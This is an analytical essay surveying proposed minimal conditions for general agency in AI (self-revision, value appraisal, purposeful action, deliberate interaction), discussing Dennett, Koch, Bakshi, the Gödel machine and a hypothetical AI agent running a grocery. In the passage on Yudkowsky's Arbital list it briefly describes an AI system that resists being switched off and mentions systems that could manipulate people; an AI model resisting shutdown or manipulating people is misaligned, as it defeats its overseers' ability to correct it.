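# Minimal Criteria for General Agency: Self-Revision, Value Appraisal, Purposeful Action and Deliberate Interaction as Tests of Artificial General Intelligence

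## General intelligence, agency and minimal conditions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose competence covers an open-ended range of tasks and situations. People have used the term for nearly thirty years without agreeing on how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform across it, or whether range and performance are the right criteria. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to two independent coinages. In 1997, Mark Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001, Shane Legg suggested it as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's description of AGI included an ability to solve varied and unfamiliar problems, but also "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".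 That last phrase requires agency, in that the system must to some extent run itself, and several writers still hold that AGI requires this. Whether they are right affects how to interpret OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived or be close, which Musser reported in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

### Intelligence and its breadth

Intelligence has no agreed definition either. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites a useful one from Wang, who defines it as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The shortage matters because a machine with a stored correct answer for every case that will ever arise has nothing to adapt to.

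General intelligence adds breadth. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, takes it to be the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. The ability to acquire competence is important to this definition because nobody already knows how to do everything. An accountant who has never baked bread, for example, can learn to bake it.

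The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a paragraph together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Other researchers in the same article disagree, partly because today's systems need far more text and computing power than a person does to learn anything.

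### Agents and agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. The entry notes that, taken loosely, this definition covers almost everything, because any two things in causal contact act on each other. Philosophers usually narrow it to intentional action. On what the entry calls the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way.

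That account fits an adult switching on a lamp but fits a bacterium badly, and some philosophers want to count bacteria as agents. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the entry discusses, proposed a "minimal agency" for such cases, in which a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. They also require the entity to maintain itself by metabolism, so their account includes bacteria but excludes all artificial systems.

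Computer scientists have tended to start with permissive definitions of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven definitions. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a motion-sensitive light switch. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the light switch as an example of agency so slight that people hardly think of it as agency. They replace the question of whether something is an agent with a profile of seven capacities. An agent can, to varying degrees, represent its surroundings, have goals, assign expected values to its possible actions, decide, plan, learn from the difference between what it expected and what happened, and do all this without outside control.

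A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has several of these capacities, and Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent. Dust drifting around the same room might trace a similar path, but its movement is not organised around a task. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition in industry either. OpenAI emphasises independent completion of a user's tasks, while Anthropic emphasises a language model's control over its own process and tools.

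The kind of agency relevant to general intelligence is general agency, the capacity to pursue aims across an open-ended range of situations. A robot vacuum cleaner lacks this capacity because it pursues only one aim, on one floor.

Agency is easily confused with autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel understand as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Many authors treat autonomy as one dimension of agency, but the two can vary independently. In a driverless taxi, for example, the passenger chooses the destination and an operator may be able to stop the car remotely. Within those limits, the car plans a route and avoids cyclists. Removing the operator would give the car more autonomy without making it better at pursuing an aim.

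A being is conscious if it has experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, distinguish this from sentience, which requires that some of the experience feel good or bad. A robot vacuum goes after dust whether or not it is conscious. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also distinguishes consciousness from general intelligence, and allows that a system might have either without the other.

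*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) defines a "moral patient" as something that matters morally in its own right and for its own sake. A newborn baby has this moral status, though it cannot carry out a plan. Moral status may still be connected to more sophisticated forms of agency. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system with no experience could count as a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, both of which involve a rich sort of agency. They do not think current systems have either.

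### Necessary, sufficient and minimal

A condition is necessary for being something if nothing can be that thing without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) illustrates this with elephants. If every elephant has a trunk, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. Some conditions are both, such as being born within the sound of Bow Bells, which is the traditional definition of a Cockney.

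A list of conditions is minimal if the conditions are jointly sufficient and dropping any one of them would admit something that does not belong. A condition can be necessary and still be redundant. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried adult man. Having no wife is also necessary for being a bachelor, but adding it to the list changes nothing because it follows from being unmarried. Bakshi therefore tests each proposed requirement for independence as well as necessity.

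Some authors offer conditions as necessary for agency without claiming that they are sufficient. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), for example, proposes that what an agent does with its input must depend on its own earlier states and outputs, and that this dependence must be able to change over time.

A list that aims at sufficiency can fail by admitting trivial systems. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, point to the Bellman equation, which underlies much of the mathematics of rational choice over time:

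$$V(x) = \max_{a} \{ F(x,a) + \beta V(T(x,a)) \}$$

The value $V$ of being in situation $x$ is the best total available from any action $a$, counting the immediate reward $F$ and the value of the situation $T(x,a)$ that the action leads to, with later rewards discounted by $\beta$. Acting optimally by this equation is too weak a criterion for agency because, as Benthall and Clark remark, there are many trivial ways to satisfy it. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, then $V = 0$ solves the equation and every action is optimal, so even an inert object such as a brick would count as a perfectly rational agent.

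A list of conditions can also fail by excluding clear cases of general intelligence. Humans are the only instance that anyone has been able to study, as Bakshi stresses, so a list that most adults would fail, such as one requiring original scientific discoveries, excludes the only uncontested example. A related mistake is to require features that humans merely happen to have, such as a childhood or a body.

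Correcting a condition that is too weak tends to make it too strong, and vice versa. A condition that requires only that a system change its own settings would admit a thermostat that learns its household's schedule. Requiring the system to rethink the standards it lives by would exclude many adults in most years of their lives.

### Scores and ways of working

Performance-based definitions of general intelligence concern what a system accomplishes, while an agency condition is a requirement on how a system works or conducts itself. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems across ten cognitive faculties and comparing each system with a sample of adults. They state explicitly that their scheme does not concern how a system achieves its results. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) finds the same approach, less openly stated, in much technical work, where AGI in effect means "high scores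 on many tasks".

Two candidates in a bookkeeping exam can hand in identical papers and get the same score even though one of them has memorised a leaked answer sheet. Defenders of measured performance can reasonably reply that new questions would catch the memoriser, and Burnell and colleagues ask for private test items for this reason. But new questions would not necessarily show what a system tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies propensities and leave them outside their ten faculties. A system may be able to correct a mistaken belief when an examiner asks, yet keep acting on that belief in the middle of a job.

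On a performance-based definition, high scores over a wide enough range also count as general intelligence itself, not just as a sign of it. A defender of agency conditions can accept the same scores as evidence, even strong evidence, and still want to know what produced them. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how something can be evidence without being the explanation. Whenever a man called Lambert is at a seminar, the seminar is good. He may make it good by contributing, or he may just be able to spot which seminars will be good. In the second case, his presence is evidence that the seminar is good but doesn't explain why.

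### Language models and fixed weights

The AI agents now in wide use run on language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called the model's weights.

Training sets a model's weights. A training program feeds the model text from a very large collection, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, writes this step as $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the error, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the shift. Developers then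 add more specialised training, for instance on human ratings of the model's answers.

After training, the developer deploys the model, or puts it to use, and its weights ordinarily stay fixed from then on. The text that goes into the model still varies, and includes instructions, the conversation so far and notes from earlier work. The software around the model, called a harness, assembles that text and carries out actions such as sending an email. It can also save notes to a file and supply them again months later, so an agent can behave differently in December because of something that happened in March, even though its weights have not changed. There are exceptions to weights staying fixed after deployment. Chai and Railton mention "test-time training", a family of methods by which an agent keeps adapting while in use.

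These points make it important to state the system boundary, which separates the system from its surroundings. The system might be the model alone, the model with its memory and tools, or the model with its developers. If an outside trainer alters a model, then on Koch's definition the model has changed but has not modified itself. If the boundary includes the trainer, the larger system has modified itself, but this does not show that the model did any more.

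### The four conditions, and a shop

No one author owns the four conditions below. They recur, under various names and among other requirements, in several proposals: Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, has axes for self-revision, social coordination and the accuracy of a world model, and *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the ability to rebuild one's own criteria of evaluation. In working form they are:

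1. *Self-revision.* The system itself brings about lasting changes in its own rules, methods or criteria.
2. *Value appraisal.* The system judges outcomes as better or worse by a standard that it holds, and acts on the judgement.
3. *Purposeful action from revisable knowledge.* The system pursues aims by means of beliefs or a world model (an internal representation that predicts what would follow from different actions). When evidence goes against these it corrects them, and the correction makes a difference to what it does next.
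4. *Deliberate interaction.* The system chooses its conduct towards other agents for the effect it expects on their beliefs, choices or commitments.

Suppose the owner of a small grocery lets an AI agent run it for a year. The agent is a language model with fixed weights, in a harness that provides an email account, control of prices and payments, and a file of notes. A part-time assistant stacks the shelves. The owner asks the agent to keep the shop profitable and the customers content, then goes away. The profit at the end of the year would give the owner a score, but checking the four conditions would require the notes, the emails and the order in which things happened.

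The agent starts out reordering milk whenever the shelf is half empty, and by March staff are pouring milk down the sink. The agent revises itself if it replaces this rule with one based on past sales for each day of the week and keeps to the new rule for the rest of the year. Ordering less on one occasion doesn't count. If the owner writes the new rule, the owner has revised the agent. The answer also depends on whether the agent includes its notes, because the model itself is unchanged and only the combination of model and notes has changed.

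In May the agent sells strawberries that are past their best at full price, and both takings and complaints rise. Value appraisal requires the agent to judge whether that week was better than one with lower takings and no complaints, and to price the next ageing batch accordingly. An agent that sent both figures to the owner and waited for a verdict would not meet this criterion. It is harder to say whether a standard that began as the owner's instruction can count as the agent's own.

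In a hot July, the agent orders ice cream because it expects the heat to increase sales. But roadworks have closed the street, and hardly anyone comes. To meet the third condition, the agent has to work out why its forecast failed, correct the forecast and cut the order. It does not meet the condition if it only notes the roadworks and leaves the order unchanged.

Then in October a supplier asks for ten per cent more. The agent offers to commit to six months of orders at the old price, because it infers from earlier emails that this supplier cares more about steady business than about margin. The offer counts as deliberate interaction because the agent chose it for this supplier. If the harness had attached the same offer to every outgoing email, the supplier might well have accepted it, but the agent would still not have met the condition.

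## Earlier lists of conditions for agents and general intelligence

Philosophers and computer scientists have been publishing lists of conditions for agents and general intelligence for fifty years. The lists differ, in large part because they serve different purposes. A philosopher who wants to know which beings have rights will pick different conditions from an engineer building a robot. Engineers also disagree with each other. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, found that authors add autonomy, reactivity, initiative or social ability to the basic idea of an agent that acts rationally, without agreeing on which of these are essential.

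### Persons and minimal agents

The oldest list here is from Daniel Dennett's 1976 essay "Conditions of Personhood". Dennett asked what makes something a person in the moral sense, a being that has rights and is responsible for its actions. He collected six themes from earlier philosophers and accepted each, on some interpretation, as a necessary condition. A person must be rational. Others must be able to explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and they must take a certain attitude towards it. It must be able to return that attitude and communicate in language, and it must be self-conscious.

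Dennett ordered the six conditions by dependence. The first three come together, reciprocity depends on them, language depends on reciprocity, and the relevant kind of self-consciousness depends on language. The link between reciprocity and language comes from Paul Grice's theory of meaning. A guest who remarks that the room is cold intends the host to recognise that she wants the window shut. A creature that could not think about other creatures' thoughts could not mean anything in this way. Dennett doubted that the six conditions could ever be sufficient. He saw them as ideals that humans only approximate, so any threshold for meeting them would be arbitrary.

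*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) adapts earlier work to machines and proposes three necessary conditions for personhood. The first is agency. A system is an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly in a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. The second is theory of mind, which means having beliefs about what others believe and being able to use them in conversation. The third is self-awareness, which has four parts. A system should know facts about itself, know that those facts apply to it, learn about itself by introspection, and be able to evaluate its own goals and change as a result. A system can know facts about itself without knowing that they apply to it. For example, it may know that models of a certain type should send regular updates but send none, because it does not know that it is a model of that type.

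The fourth part, which resembles self-revision, comes from Harry Frankfurt's view that persons have preferences about their own preferences. Ward knew of no test for it in AI systems, although there was some evidence for the other three in language models. Ward also left open whether a person needs a body, and whether several running copies of a model would be one person or many.

Bacteria fall far short of both lists. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde looked for conditions that a bacterium could meet. They gathered definitions of agency from robotics, AI and biology, and objected that most relied on words such as "goal" and "action", which need defining as much as "agent" does. They drew three conditions for minimal agency from what the definitions had in common.

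The first, individuality, requires that the system mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and some papers make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell produces its own membrane. The second, interactional asymmetry, requires that the system be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. Energy is a poor guide to this, since a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. So is the pattern of movement, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker idea, that the agent changes the terms of the interaction:

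$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here the state of the system, $S$, and the state of the environment, $E$, affect each other symmetrically under a set of conditions $Q$, such as whether there is ground underfoot. The asymmetry is in the third equation, where the system's own state alters one or more of those conditions, $p$, for some interval $T$. The diver does this by pushing off, and then falls under gravity.

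The third condition is normativity, which means that the agent can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they are not actions because no norm of hers governs them. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten has a norm, since its temperature must stay within limits, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

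Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the three conditions are jointly sufficient and that no two are enough. But they also describe individuality as a precondition for the other two. If so, anything that meets the other two also meets individuality, so those two would be enough and individuality would be redundant. Their final definition is broader than the metabolic one that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to them. It covers any organisation that sustains itself partly by regulating its interactions with its environment, and they state that this need not be a living organism. Ordinary robots still don't qualify, because a designer or observer decides what counts as success for them.

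### What builders and safety researchers wanted

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wanted a theory of the human mind that would run on a computer. *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, by Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, describes a cognitive architecture as the fixed structure within which thinking takes place. Newell's 1990 list of requirements for the human architecture includes flexible and goal-directed behaviour, learning, language, life in a social community, self-awareness and having arisen by evolution. The evolutionary requirement is sensible for a theory of the human mind, but as a condition of general intelligence it would exclude anything that people design.

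Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, chose requirements for an agent without copying human biology. They described under eight headings the world in which an agent has to work, then derived twelve requirements from that description. In their description, the environment is complex and changeable, tasks can be new, other agents affect the results, computing resources are limited, and the agent exists for a long time. The requirements include beliefs that do not depend on the agent's current perceptions, knowledge about its own thinking, and the ability to learn as it goes along. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, reprinted both lists with small changes.

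The advantage of this method is that each requirement addresses a problem that any agent in such a world would face. Laird and Wray proposed the twelve requirements as necessary but assumed that they were not yet sufficient. The list omits any requirement for dealing with other agents, even though the description of the world includes them.

Laird and Wray required a "fixed structure for all tasks". Adams and colleagues, among other changes, required only that new tasks should not call for reprogramming. Their condition permits self-revision but does not require it. A system may change its own structure drastically, provided that the agent makes the change and not the programmer.

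Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) included self-understanding and self-control in their description of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence*. They wanted to name a small field of research and distinguish it from chess programs and pure theory. They offered the description "loosely speaking", and their preface does not argue that a system without self-control would fail to be generally intelligent. The description is better evidence of what they hoped to build than of what general intelligence requires.

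*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter in the same book that had appeared online in 2002, does defend its choices. Voss was designing a prototype for his company and asked what it would need in order to learn anything at all. He concluded that it must recognise patterns, relate them to each other, learn actions, evaluate feedback from a goal system, and adjust its own settings, such as how fast it learns. Its goals could be built in, supplied from outside or generated by the system. Eventually it would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately.

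Voss postponed language, formal logic and robotics, which he considered a "costly sideshow" at that stage. He argued that full senses and movement are not essential, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. He expected language to grow out of roughly animal-level abilities, whereas current language models acquired language first.

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist, had systems such as driverless cars in mind. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, divides the work of an autonomous agent into five functions: perceiving, building a model of the environment, managing goals, planning, and producing and applying knowledge. His test of intelligence, however, mentions none of them. System $S_1$ can replace system $S_2$ at a task if it succeeds wherever $S_2$ does:

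$$\forall t \in \mathrm{Dom}(x): \quad P(t, C[S_2](t)) \Rightarrow P(t, C[S_1](t))$$

In this formula, $t$ is a test case, $C$ is the setting, and $P$ is the criterion of success. A car could pass by completing every journey that a human driver would have completed, regardless of how it worked internally. The formula is therefore a performance-based criterion, and the five functions describe how a system might meet it. Sifakis adds that cars that each drive safely can still cause a traffic jam together, so a group of agents also needs coordination. Designers could supply that coordination as fixed rules, but then the cars would not be interacting deliberately.

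*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from an observer who mistakes a human for a machine. The observer would see four core functions, which are perceiving, remembering, describing things in words and moving. These form the first layer. A second layer evaluates what the system perceives and remembers in order to choose a fitting action, and a third can rebuild the other two, including the criteria of evaluation. A system with only the first two layers has what the paper classes as weak autonomy, because it chooses the means to goals that others set. Adding the third layer lets it set its own goals. The paper leaves out consciousness and emotion because an outside observer cannot confirm them and does not need to in order to treat the system as a social partner. But the observer cannot see evaluation or self-modification either, and if behaviour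 is good enough evidence for those, it could in principle be evidence for emotion too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Advanced agent properties*, published on Arbital, lists properties that could make an AI system powerful enough to need special safety measures. He states that they are not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, since a system could become powerful in several ways. One of his examples is a system that resists being switched off, which must know that it runs on a computer with an off switch and must choose actions by their consequences for its goals. The list also includes modelling other agents' minds, general intelligence and self-improvement. Yudkowsky treats the last two as distinct concepts and considers it unknown whether self-improvement requires general intelligence. Anyone who includes self-revision in a definition of general intelligence therefore has to explain why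 it belongs there.

### Bakshi's twenty-three constraints

In July 2026, Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, proposed the longest and most recent list, which groups twenty-three constraints on general intelligence into eight clusters.

| Cluster | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Representational granularity, attentional resource, causal reasoning, curiosity |
| Identity and continuity | Continuity of identity, self-model, semantic stability |
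| Learning and knowledge | Narrative reasoning, error correction, layered learning, cultural transmission |
| Social systems | Social intelligence, structured disagreement |
| Institutional systems | Institutional intelligence, interpretation, systemic coherence |
| Economics and evolution | Evolutionary dynamics, incentive compatibility |
| Human foundations | Embodiment, emotion and valuation, intrinsic goal formation |
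| Environment and context | Symbol grounding, time horizon |

Symbol grounding is the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for, which nobody could learn from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Incentive compatibility includes the ability to reason about agents with private information and conflicting interests. Bakshi examines these two in depth, along with causal reasoning, embodiment, cultural transmission and institutional intelligence. The other seventeen are candidates that still need fuller investigation.

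Bakshi drew the candidates from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, with science fiction as a source of ideas but not of evidence. A candidate had to satisfy four rules:

1. *Necessity.* Any general intelligence would require the property, and not just humans.
2. *Independence.* The constraint does not follow from another entry and is not a case of one.
3. *Level specificity.* It operates at a level of description that no other entry captures.
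4. *Evidence.* At least two independent empirical or theoretical traditions support it.

Bakshi's main argument depends on the levels of description and is adapted from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Economics has laws about money, but money can be coins, paper or computer entries, so it corresponds to no single physical kind and nobody can translate the economic laws neatly into physics. Bakshi holds that the constraints are related in the same way. Causal reasoning belongs to a computational level and incentive compatibility to an economic one, and a complete account of the first would not explain the second. Bakshi concludes that progress on one constraint is not in itself progress on the others, so no single advance in design can produce AGI.

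The conclusion does not follow from the premise, because two things that need separate descriptions can still have a common cause. A good night's sleep improves a person's arithmetic, driving and temper, although none of these can be defined in terms of the others. Similarly, one new training method could improve both causal reasoning and bargaining. Whether any method does so is an empirical question. Bakshi partly accepts this by making five testable predictions, one of which would fail if a single innovation produced significant gains on three constraints at two or more levels.

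Bakshi's evidence so far is mixed. Bakshi cites a relevant finding that gains from reinforcement learning often disappear outside the area of training, as well as results from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5 per cent on the first version in December 2024, and similar models then scored at most about 20 per cent on the second. But both versions test the same kind of puzzle-solving, so the drop shows poor transfer to harder puzzles, not a barrier between levels. The scores also date from 2024 and 2025, so they are a weak guide to current models.

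### Human requirements and human accidents

Bakshi relies on the necessity rule to keep human peculiarities off the list, but the rule seems to have done little to exclude them. Bakshi reduced thirty candidates to twenty-three by merging four pairs into single entries, folding two more candidates into embodiment, and dropping multi-agent coordination because two other entries already covered it. All seven reductions were due to overlap, and none were made because only humans need the candidate.

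Several of the remaining conditions may not be necessary. Bakshi regards it as unresolved whether general intelligence requires curiosity, a continuous identity, layered learning or goals of its own, and concedes that the case for necessity is weaker for embodiment and social intelligence than for symbol grounding and causal reasoning. A strict reading of the first rule would exclude the doubtful conditions until someone had argued that they are necessary.

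Evolutionary dynamics is an especially poor fit, because it describes where human intelligence came from. Suppose engineers built an exact physical copy of an adult accountant. The copy would have no evolutionary history, but it could learn to bake bread just as well as the original could.

One problem is that Bakshi defines necessity too broadly. A property counts as necessary if lacking it would prevent competence across "some non-trivial class of domains". People with no sense of smell cannot become perfumers or judge wine, but nobody thinks general intelligence requires a sense of smell. Requiring a property to matter in every domain would be too strict, since hardly any property would qualify.

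The evidence rule does not help much either, because anthropology, law and economics all mostly study human beings. If research in all three shows that social life shapes intelligence, that confirms it for only one species.

Three other methods are better. Laird and Wray derived requirements from problems that the environment poses, which leaves open how a system solves them. For example, an agent with limited information needs some way to correct its mistakes, but it may not need a human kind of memory to do so. Voss looked for people who lack a feature and are intelligent anyway. Such cases can refute a claim that the feature is necessary, but they cannot establish one. His examples of Keller and Hawking don't show that a mind could develop with no body at all, because Keller had touch and Hawking could move normally when he was young. The third method is to build an artificial system without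 the feature and see what it fails to learn.

### The lists and the four conditions

In the table below, "yes" means a list includes something close to the condition, and "partly" means it includes a weaker or narrower version. A list may include items that its author did not consider necessary.

| List | Self-revision | Value appraisal | Purposeful action from revisable knowledge | Deliberate interaction | Body, emotion, consciousness |
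|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett (1976) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Self-consciousness |
| Newell (1990) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Self-awareness, realisable in neurons |
| Voss (2002) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Senses and actuators, real or virtual |
| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Partly | No | Partly | No | None |
| Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) | No | Partly | Partly | No | Self-maintaining organisation |
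| Laird and Wray (2010) | Partly | No | Yes | No | None |
| Arbital (undated) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Sifakis (2023) | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Sensors and actuators |
| *Constitutive Components* (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Physical movement |
| Ward (2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Self-awareness, with embodiment left open |
| Bakshi (2026) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Embodiment and emotion |

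Purposeful action is the only condition that appears in some form on every list. Barandiaran and colleagues require the weakest version, since the bacterium they count as an agent acts without beliefs. Self-revision is also common, but several authors require only learning, which may leave a system's methods and criteria unchanged.

Four of the lists omit deliberate interaction, and whether a list includes it depends largely on the list's purpose. Dennett and Ward asked who belongs in a community of persons, and Yudkowsky asked which systems could manipulate people, so all three had to consider other minds. Voss, like Laird and Wray, was designing a single learner. Their omission is only weak evidence that general intelligence does not require deliberate interaction, because they were not trying to settle that question.

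Only Bakshi lists emotion as a separate requirement, and most authors who require some kind of body would accept sensors and motors. Fewer authors require conscious experience than the last column might suggest. Ward, for instance, defines self-awareness by what a system can know and do, without deciding whether it has any experience.

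## Sustained self-revision

Several of the earlier lists require only learning. A shop agent that finds out the new price of milk has learned something, but it still orders milk as before. To revise itself, it would have to change how it decides what to order. Koch distinguishes the two by asking what part of the system changed, what changed it, and by what standard the system kept the change.

### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

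Koch divides a system's organisation into three parts. Functional rules, such as a habit, a strategy or the weights of a neural network, are fairly stable structures that constrain a whole class of operations. Modification mechanisms are whatever can change those rules, and evaluation criteria determine which changes the system keeps. When a developer trains a language model, the weights are rules, the program that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the measure of error is a criterion. The lowest level of rules governs particular responses, while control rules govern how lower-level rules apply or change.

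In an ordinary mathematical model of change, only a system's state varies. The hands of a clock move all day while the mechanism that moves them stays as it was. Koch lets state and organisation change together:

$$(x', \mathcal{O}') = F(x, \mathcal{O}, W)$$

Here $x$ is the system's state, $\mathcal{O}$ its organisation (the rules $\Phi$, mechanisms $M$ and criteria $N$) and $W$ the state of its surroundings. A prime marks the value one step later. Because $\mathcal{O}$ appears on the right-hand side, the way a system works now helps determine how it will work next.

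Koch then sorts cases into regimes by the deepest part of the system that changes. In the fixed regime, the system acts but its organisation stays the same. In the local regime, it changes a low-level rule but keeps the same mechanism and criterion. In the structural regime, it changes a control rule or a modification mechanism. In a further regime, which belongs with value appraisal, the criterion changes.

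The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of mental flexibility, involves all these levels. A participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the experimenter changes the rule without saying so. Putting a red card on the red pile is an action. "Sort by colour" is a rule that covers many such actions. Above that is a strategy for when to abandon a rule, and a participant who learns to switch after two errors instead of five has changed the strategy. One round of results may not reveal which level has changed, so Koch proposes a transfer test. A local change should alter what the system does on the task it has practised but leave its way of learning largely unchanged, while a structural change should alter how it learns across several tasks.

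The depth of a change is separate from whether the system has any grasp of what it is changing. A change is blind if no representation of the rule or mechanism being changed plays a part in it, as when practice shifts a tennis player's swing without her noticing. It is reflexive if such a representation helps bring the change about. Having the representation is not enough, since someone with a complete map of her own brain could look up a synapse but still be unable to adjust it. Self-revision, as defined here, can be blind or reflexive, because it requires only that the system itself bring about the change.

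Whether a system brought about a change in itself depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, as the example of the outside trainer showed, and on the period considered. Pulling a hand back from a hot pan is a fixed response over one second, but conditioning over a longer time can change the spinal circuits behind a reflex. A claim of self-revision is therefore incomplete without both a boundary and a period.

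### Five cases

A language model with fixed weights changes its state with every word it reads. If a user shows it three sentences in an invented language with their translations, it may translate a fourth correctly, but its weights do not change and it loses the skill when the conversation ends. The model by itself is therefore in the fixed regime throughout its use, however capable it is.

If the boundary includes a memory file, the answer depends on what the notes contain. "The dairy is shut on Mondays" is a belief about the world, which falls under the third condition. "Order milk according to past sales for the same weekday" is a rule, so adopting it is a local change. "At the end of each month, drop any ordering rule that led to waste" governs other rules, so adopting it is a structural change. A note also has to affect what the agent does. If the agent writes the weekday rule in March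 but goes on reordering whenever the shelf is half empty, writing the note has not changed its rules. Deleting the note and checking whether the orders change would show whether it has any effect.

An agent that rewrites its own code can easily reach the structural regime, because the code that makes the edits can itself be edited. Rewriting the function that formats its emails is a local change, but rewriting the procedure that finds and fixes its faults may change every later fix. Koch notes that this makes deep changes riskier, since a system that damages its means of revision may lose the ability to detect the damage.

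A laboratory's whole training process includes the model, the training program, the data and the staff. In this larger system, an ordinary training run is a local change, and adopting a better training algorithm is a structural one. The structural change is usually reflexive as well, because researchers discuss an algorithm before they replace it. But this is self-revision by the laboratory rather than by the model.

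People revise themselves in all these ways. Suppose a man looks at his phone whenever his work gets dull. If the phone breaks and the urge has faded by the time he replaces it, the change is local and blind, and is largely due to the broken phone. If he notices the pattern and starts leaving the phone in another room, his idea of the habit has helped to change it. If he then uses the same method, removing the temptation, to cut down on late-night snacks and online shopping, the change is structural because he has changed how he changes habits.

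People can revise themselves without access to the neural machinery involved, and their accounts of the revision may be wrong. Koch cites an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which people gave reasons for choices they had not made. A test of self-revision that relied on the subject's own explanation would therefore work poorly even for humans.

The man also relies on an external aid, his calendar, much as the note-writing agent relies on a file, so it would be inconsistent to count his calendar but not the agent's notes. However, he would go on learning without the calendar, whereas a model with fixed weights would keep nothing without the file.

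### Proving that a change is worth making

The most demanding form of self-revision on paper is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the program starts with one part that deals with its surroundings and another that searches for proofs. Built-in axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what the designers know about the surroundings, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

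$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

In this formula, $s$ is the state of the machine, including its program, and $Env$ is the state of its surroundings. The reward at each step is $r(\tau)$, the machine's life ends at $T$, and $E_\mu$ is the average over what might happen, weighted by probability. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with candidate proofs. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

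$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the program as it is}).$$

If the program is left unchanged, it continues searching, so the proof must show that making this rewrite now is preferable to waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal, although it is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial search method.

Some proofs should be easy. Schmidhuber imagines an agent whose fridge is empty at 8:00 in the evening, when the shop closes at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can quickly prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry.

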